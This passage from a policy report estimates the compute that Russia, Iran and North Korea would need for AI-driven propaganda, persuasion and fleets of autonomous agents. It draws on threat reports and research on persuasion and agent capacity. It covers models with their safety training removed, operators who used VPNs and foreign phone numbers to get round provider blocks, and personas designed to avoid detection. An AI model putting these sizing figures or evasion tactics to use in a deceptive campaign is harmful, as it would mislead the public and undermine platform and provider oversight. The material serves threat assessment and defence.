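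People also tend to be online at the same time. If all the conversations took place within four hours each evening, the operator would need six times as many servers, about 4 with summaries or 34 with full histories. The figure of 34 is probably too high, because most of that work is reading, which servers do much faster than writing.

### Video

Video generators refine all the frames of a clip together over many passes rather than writing one token after another, so the standard throughput figure applies only indirectly. As a rough assumption, five seconds of video takes 1 to 30 minutes on one data-centre chip, depending on the model, resolution and number of passes. At that rate, a 30-second video made of six clips takes six minutes to three hours. In that time, the same chip could process 360,000 to 10.8 million tokens of text, enough for 360 to 10,800 posts.

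| Daily output | Compute per item | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million short posts | 1,000 tokens | 1.5 |
| 10,000 rewritten articles | 4,000 tokens | Less than 0.1 |
| 100,000 conversations, spread over the day | 4,650 to 39,000 tokens | 0.7 to 6 |
| 10,000 videos of 30 seconds | 6 to 180 chip-minutes | 5 to 160 |
| 1 million videos of 30 seconds | 6 to 180 chip-minutes | 520 to 16,000 |

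A million videos a day would therefore take at least 4,000 chips. That is a large part of what Russia probably has, and more than even the high estimates for Iran or North Korea. If generation speed is at the slow end of the range, North Korea could not make even 10,000 videos a day.

An influence operation probably has little need for a million different videos, since one convincing forgery can reach everyone. A single server would take between 3 and 90 minutes to generate a two-minute fake interview. Swapping a face or dubbing a voice onto real footage usually takes even less compute.

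### Campaigns on old and small hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the compute needed to run several harmful campaigns with models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at RAND, based each campaign on a real case. The disinformation campaign copied a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the Brexit referendum. The others were email fraud, phone scams with cloned voices, and the production of about 100,000 fake nude images.

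Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each kind of output needed on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, and randomly varied the size and duration of the campaigns. Each simulated disinformation campaign lasted 15 to 30 days and produced 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens. Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as background research and reasoning.

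A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri put their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars. Ten V100s have roughly the arithmetic speed of one H100, and even the low estimate for North Korea is several times that amount.

The result depends on the size of the campaign. At the working rate, one modern server could write all 100,000 posts in about three and a half hours, so a state might want far more posts than Puri simulated. Puri replies that scale does not always bring impact, and notes that many people think the original network influenced the referendum. That influence is hard to establish, since 65,000 tweets are a tiny share of what people read in two weeks. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for such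 a campaign.

### How real operations have run their models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the best-documented operation with its own hardware. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites that year. The security company believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for the servers.

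CopyCop very likely uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and no safeguards. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Dougan spoke of an uncensored Llama model at a Moscow event, and a French television interview showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future gives no chip count, but a model of this size needs 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and less when compressed, so it fits on one good gaming graphics card. If each of 300 sites published 20 rewritten articles a day, one eight-chip server running GLM-5.3 could produce a day's articles in under an hour.

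The small model has caused visible mistakes. Some CopyCop articles contained the model's remarks about its instructions, including a note that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future thinks removing the safeguards may have made the model worse at following instructions. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, and an operator can download one with its safeguards already removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 public repositories of open-weight models with altered safety training.

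Other Russian and Iranian operators have used American companies' hardware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four accounts that used Claude to write for Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik. Three more accounts belonged to people working within or for Iranian state propaganda bodies, who used Claude for campaign plans, fake personas and content in six languages. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and registered with foreign phone numbers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who also used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which they used to promote a fake think tank.

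The work in these cases would have fitted on one server, so they do not show that Russia or Iran lacks the chips for propaganda. The operators may just have wanted a better model without having to run one. Using a hosted model exposed them, because Anthropic could read conversations in which the Iranians named their own institutions. Losing access may not stop such work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some actors move to open-source models after it blocked them. Mali's government, for example, ended up running its surveillance platform locally.

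A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These large state operations involve at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see operations that use their own services, so their reports probably undercount operations that run entirely on local models.

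### Whether more compute persuades better

A state with few chips would be at a disadvantage if larger models were much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them.

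Ten times as much training compute made a model 1.59 points more persuasive on average. By that trend, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters should be less than three points more persuasive than the 8-billion version, although it takes 50 times as much arithmetic per token. Among models that their developers had trained to converse, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought were equal in size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which is more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

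Training for persuasion also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, a reward model, to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The persuader generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model was used to select one. This raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

That result understates the compute the small model needed, because a version of GPT-4o served as the reward model and scored every candidate. If a state used GLM-5.3 to both generate and score candidates in the 100,000 daily conversations, it would need about nine servers instead of one, even with summaries. It would also need training data like the study's 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion, which a covert operator would find hard to collect.

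Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so an operator with spare compute would do better to use it for conversations than for more posts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, which weakens the case for using compute to profile every target in detail.

In the 2026 study of 18,978 conversations, the best AI systems beat champion debaters by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person, which left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert persona has to write this way to pass as human, so it would still be as persuasive as a coached champion but would lose the advantage that comes from long, instant replies full of factual claims.

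Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. An operator could repeat the conversations cheaply, but would have to get people to keep talking. The participants were paid volunteers, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Few people would spend that long arguing about politics with a stranger.

### Accounts and attention

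Influence operations run out of fake accounts long before they run out of chips. In one campaign, about a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, OpenAI found instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, a million posts a day would take 50,000 accounts. A commercial platform that Anthropic traced to a company in Istanbul ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X to influence Malaysian politics. If each account posted 20 times a day, one server could generate a day's posts for all of them in about 40 minutes.

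Each account needs an internet address that does not expose it as fake and a history that looks real, and the platform can delete it at any time. When the Chinese operators ran a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, by the operators' count. YouTube videos from the campaign had at most four views each.

Even an account that survives needs followers. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both, so the accounts' existing audiences probably explain most of the difference.

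Researchers often measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one platform and no spread beyond the operation's own accounts) to 6. Category 3 means content reached real communities on several platforms, and category 4 means it reached mainstream media. The table gives the ratings from Recorded Future, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the Chinese campaigns in the last row, which spread criticism of American data centres and tariffs.

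| Operation | Where the model ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Its own servers, very likely | Usually 3 or 4, at least once 5 |
| Articles by a fake academic in African media (Russia) | OpenAI | Low 4 |
| Rybar (Russia) | OpenAI | High 3 |
| Fake think tank (Russia) | OpenAI | Low 3 |
| Iranian state bodies | Anthropic | 3 |
| Malaysian election platform (Turkey) | Anthropic | 2 |
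| Data centre and tariff campaigns (China) | OpenAI | 1 |

CopyCop probably has one of the weakest models in the table and the widest reach. It relies on social media influencers to spread its stories, and it probably publishes less than some other Russian networks. The fake academic's articles reached category 4 because real news sites printed them, though the operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. The fake think tank hardly needed AI to fill its website, since 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

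The volume of articles may matter more when the target is a chatbot. Recorded Future warns that large numbers of pro-Russian articles could influence chatbots that search the web or are trained on it. A chatbot can keep processing repetitive articles after a person would stop reading, and it may treat the same story on several sites as confirmation. Operators therefore have a reason to publish far more than people will read, but rewriting an article takes so little compute that one server could still produce a large number.

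### Coordinated personas

Agents might weaken several of these limits at once. Today's operations are often detected because they repeat themselves. Anthropic spotted one network of about 70 fake news sites partly because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. An agent could give each persona its own opinions, writing style and daily habits, join a community months before raising politics, and drop arguments that get no response. Several personas could support one another to make a fringe view look common. A few people could then supervise work that now takes the Chinese operation hundreds of staff.

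Parts of this already exist in the Malaysian platform, whose software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, changed their internet addresses and targeted voters in all 222 constituencies. But Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's content had reached real communities. The platform's own records showed millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the software was designed to produce artificial views. One case is weak evidence about what better agents could do, and a persona that passes for a real person is less likely to appear in a threat report.

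Personas of this kind would use much more compute than simple posts. If each ran one 100-step agent session a day, 10,000 personas would need 2 to 16 servers, and 100,000 would need 23 to 160. A fleet of 160 servers has about 1,300 chips, which Russia could spare, Iran might have and North Korea almost certainly does not. To use that many chips, though, an operator would have to create 100,000 convincing accounts, about a hundred times as many as the Malaysian platform had, and keep them active.

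## Compute needs of fleets of autonomous agents

Fleets of agents need the most compute of the three uses because some of their jobs have no natural end, such as probing thousands of networks for new weaknesses, reading dissidents' messages or maintaining fake identities for years. A state that wants agents to do these jobs around the clock has to set chips aside for them permanently, whereas chips used for a break-in or a batch of posts are free for other work once the job is done.

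### What one agent takes up

A working agent needs computation for the tokens it processes and memory for its KV cache. In the 100-step session described earlier, the agent writes 50,000 tokens at 30 tokens per second and waits one second for each of 100 tool results. This takes about half an hour, so an agent running continuously completes 49 sessions a day. One eight-chip server can process 640 to 4,400 such sessions a day, depending on how well its cache works. It can therefore support 13 to 90 continuously running agents, or 1.6 to 11 per chip.

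With GLM-5.3, 90 agents would also fill about 330 gigabytes of cache, since their histories would average about 80,000 tokens each. Eight H200s can hold both that cache and the 4-bit version of the model. Eight H100s would have only about 240 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 65 agents.

A thousand of these agents would occupy 11 to 77 servers every day of the year. In less than two days, they would use as much compute as the campaign against 1,000 networks needed at its low budget, which was 19 server-days.

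Agents that mostly wait need much less fast memory. If an agent sends a message and the reply is likely to come the next day, the operator can move the agent's cache to disk and give the fast memory to another agent. Ten thousand fake identities that are each active for half an hour a day need only about as much fast memory as 200 agents that run continuously. But SemiAnalysis describes sudden bursts of sub-agents in real agent traffic, so the operator needs some spare capacity.

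### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. They started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory attached to advanced accelerators, because its supply limits how many accelerators manufacturers can build. From projected shipments for 2025 to 2027, they worked out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the memory would allow. They then multiplied:

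**agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip**

An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. Li and Bye found that agents running the most capable models would supply as many hours of work a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so these figures correspond to about 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which needs far fewer chips per agent, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion.

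The number of agents per chip explains the difference. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 on V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and the range for the most capable models would be one to five agents per chip. That number of chips looks plausible, because it equals about 75 million H100s in arithmetic speed, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

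The estimate is too high, though, as a forecast of how many agents will be at work. Data centres may not be ready when the chips are, and developers will use many of the chips to train models and run experiments. Li and Bye assumed in their revenue estimate that only 20% of the compute would serve paying customers. At that share, the chips would run 7 to 33 million of the most capable agents. Epoch AI describes the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound.

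### From new chips to old ones

The figure of 57.5 comes from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens, and adds sessions until the server misses a target. The easiest target requires three-quarters of replies to run at 30 tokens per second or faster and 95% to start within ten seconds. On the same test, an H200 supports 1.4 agents, so the newer chip supports about 41 times as many.

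Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 on 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips gives a similar result for the new hardware. With 25,000-token prompts, those chips could generate 6 billion tokens per second, enough for about 50 sessions per chip at 35 tokens per second per session. Each chip could support about 170 sessions with 8,000-token prompts, but only 4 with 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI assumes the whole prompt is processed again for every 1,000 tokens of output, so for agents with a good cache, the number of sessions should fall less as their histories grow.

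Memory accounts for much of the gap between the GB300 and the H200. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits. On eight H200s, that leaves about 41 gigabytes per chip for the cache. GB300s come in racks of 72 that work as one machine, and a single copy of the model spread across the rack leaves about 276 gigabytes per chip. The GB300 can also calculate in 4 bits, which the H200 can't, and the fast links across the rack allow much bigger batches.

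The H100 does even worse, because V4 Pro does not fit on one eight-chip H100 server. In SemiAnalysis' tests of R1, which also does not fit, the H100 produced between a thirteenth and a little under half as much output as the H200. Applying those ratios to V4 Pro gives 0.1 to 0.65 agents per H100.

Better software could narrow these gaps. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a test in which tuned software ran a smaller DeepSeek model on B200 chips at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a free serving program. The tuned B200s beat every comparable published result for GB300s. doubleAI sells this kind of tuning, and its result may not carry over to older chips. But Nvidia has little reason to tune an old chip for a benchmark it uses to advertise a new one, so 1.4 agents per H200 is probably an underestimate.

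### Clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips

The table multiplies these figures by cluster size. The row for GLM-5.3 uses the 1.6 to 11 agents per chip calculated above. The last row shows how many agents a rival with new chips and a leading closed model could run.

| Chip and model | Agents per chip | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, V4 Pro | 0.1 to 0.65 | 10 to 65 | 100 to 650 | 1,000 to 6,500 |
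| H200, V4 Pro | 1.4 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| H200, GLM-5.3 | 1.6 to 11 | 160 to 1,100 | 1,600 to 11,000 | 16,000 to 110,000 |
| GB300, V4 Pro | 57.5 | 5,750 | 57,500 | 575,000 |
| GB300, leading closed model | 1 to 5 | 100 to 500 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10,000 to 50,000 |

Ten thousand chips is at the top of the likely range for Russia. A thousand is within the range for Iran, and a hundred is within the range for North Korea. The H100 row is probably the best guide for all three, though it overstates capacity where the chips are A100s or older.

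A small number of new chips could provide more capacity than a large number of older ones. One rack of 72 GB300s could run about 4,100 V4 Pro agents, as many as 3,000 H200s could run. The rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it would be much harder to smuggle and maintain than an ordinary server.

The US Cyber Mission Force, which carries out the American military's cyber operations, has roughly 6,000 people. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2024 that North Korea had about 8,400 people in its hacking units. A thousand H200s running V4 Pro would supply as many working hours a week as about 5,900 full-time staff, close to the size of the US force. A thousand H100s would supply the hours of 420 to 2,700 staff. Ten thousand H200s would supply the hours of 59,000, more than most outside estimates of the US National Security Agency's workforce.

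Hours are a poor measure of work, however. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's real tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are better than any model a state can download. Agents also can't recruit a source or install a listening device, jobs that large intelligence services employ many people to do.

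### Counting workers by tokens or by brains

A year before Li and Bye's estimate, in October 2025, Epoch AI used another method to work out how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy:

**digital workers = tokens the developer's chips process per day ÷ tokens one person gets through per day**

OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch AI estimated that they could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, was about 20 trillion. The combined estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

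A person's daily token use is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run 80 million AI workers. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

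An older approach divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's median. (Epoch AI put the gap at 500 times, which does not match its own figures.)

Dividing each result by the number of chips makes the methods easier to compare. In the row for sessions, each H200 is counted as one H100-equivalent and each agent as 4.2 workers.

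| Method | Workers per H100-equivalent | Workers on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | About 170 | 170,000 |
| Tokens, from METR's software tasks | 5 to 50 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | About 15 | 15,000 |
| Sessions of V4 Pro on H200s | About 6 | 5,900 |
| Human brain | About 0.2 | 200 |

The brain method gives the lowest number because it assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-5 writing at 30 tokens per second needs only 3 to 18 trillion operations per second, 55 to 330 times less. The brain figure is also very uncertain.

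Most of the remaining spread comes from assumptions about how much work a token does. If a model's token does as much as a token of human thought, matching one human worker takes 240,000 tokens a day. If the model takes a longer route to the same result, it may take 8 million. The session method avoids this problem by counting how many agents can be active at an acceptable speed instead of measuring their output. It gives a lower number than most of the token estimates, partly because it reserves memory for each agent's history.

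A security service mainly wants to know how much work its chips can finish, and METR's tasks come closest to measuring that. Results on those tasks suggest that 1,000 modern chips could do as much work as 5,000 to 50,000 people. That estimate applies only to software tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and every method gives an estimate of zero for work the model can't do.

### Absolute numbers or relative share

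These figures support two opposite views of what a mid-tier state could do with a fleet. One is that serious harm requires a certain number of agents, so a state with that many is dangerous no matter how many its rivals have. The other is that outcomes depend on each side's share of the world's agents, so a state with thousands matters little against rivals with millions.

Some attacks need little compute, which supports the view that a state needs only a threshold amount, however much its rivals have. GLM-5.3 built each of its Firefox exploits in roughly one server-day, regardless of how many chips were in American data centres. If a thousand agents can each work inside a different company's network, a state with a thousand H200s has enough chips to do a great deal of damage.

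The argument for judging these states by their share of compute is that they are so far behind. By the end of 2027, a state with 10,000 H100s would have about 1/7,500 of the total arithmetic speed in Li and Bye's projection. If everyone ran V4 Pro, the state would have an even smaller share of the agents, at most one in 290,000, because each newer chip can run many more agents than an H100.

The gap is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Broadcom shipped AI chips for Google equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 200 times the 10,000 at the top of the likely range for Russia's entire stock. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300, according to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). That is Nvidia's own best case, but even a small part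 of that gain would widen the gap.

Which view is right depends on whether the rival's agents interfere with the state's operations. Millions of agents writing software for American banks, for example, do not protect a water company in Poland.

A government doing domestic surveillance does not have to compete with a rival. If it watched 100,000 people who each wrote 10,000 tokens of messages a day, reading every message once would mean processing a billion tokens a day, which would take less than two servers. Theft, extortion and sabotage against poorly defended organisations also fit the threshold view, as does any operation that only has to succeed once.

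A state's share of the world's compute decides how well it can compete in AI research, in the race to find flaws in widely used software, and in any attempt to match a rival's economy by adding artificial workers. Dean expected a leading company in 2027 to use only about 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. A mid-tier state that used all its chips to run research agents would have none left to test their ideas.

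Attacks on well-defended targets fall in between. A ministry may run its own agents to watch for intruders, and the outcome then depends on how many agents each side has there. A state with a thousand agents can use them all against one target and may outnumber the defending agents for a time. But the number needed is likely to rise as defenders add agents and fix old weaknesses, so a fleet that is large enough in 2026 may be too small in 2028.

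### Quality and speed

More agents can't always make up for a weaker model. Suppose a job takes 50 decisions in a row and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time finishes 61% of its attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes 8%. The weaker model needs about eight times as many attempts for each success, and in an intrusion every failed attempt may alert the target. If the model can't do a necessary step at all, running more agents won't help.

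In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can dramatically increase what AI can do. That doubt seems well founded where the agents share one hard problem, since the teams in Ord's analysis gained much less than their numbers would suggest. It matters less for a fleet in which each agent has its own target, because those agents don't need to cooperate.

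A rival that uses leading models can also run far fewer agents on each chip. By Li and Bye's figures, a chip that runs one to five agents on a leading model could run more than 50 on V4 Pro. A state that relies on downloaded models therefore has a smaller deficit in agents than it would if its models were as demanding as its rival's, though its agents will fail more often on hard jobs.

Faster output for each user also reduces the number of sessions a chip can run. In a test of V4 Pro from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 produced a total of 255 tokens per second when each user received 75, which is three or four sessions per chip. The GB300 ran 57.5 sessions per chip at 30 tokens per second each. Speed explains only part of this difference, because the chips and the tests also differ.

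In Dean's forecast, a leading company runs about a million AI researchers by the end of 2027, each at 500 words per second, or 50 times the speed of human thought. That is about 22 times as fast as an agent running at 30 tokens per second. A state with old chips could not match that speed by adding more of them, because each step of a task has to wait for the one before.

The agents' speed hardly matters for surveillance or a slow search through stolen files, and the operator can even slow them down to run more on each chip. But speed matters a lot inside a defended network. If the defender's agents are 22 times as fast as the intruder's, they may shut the intruder out before it finishes its next step.
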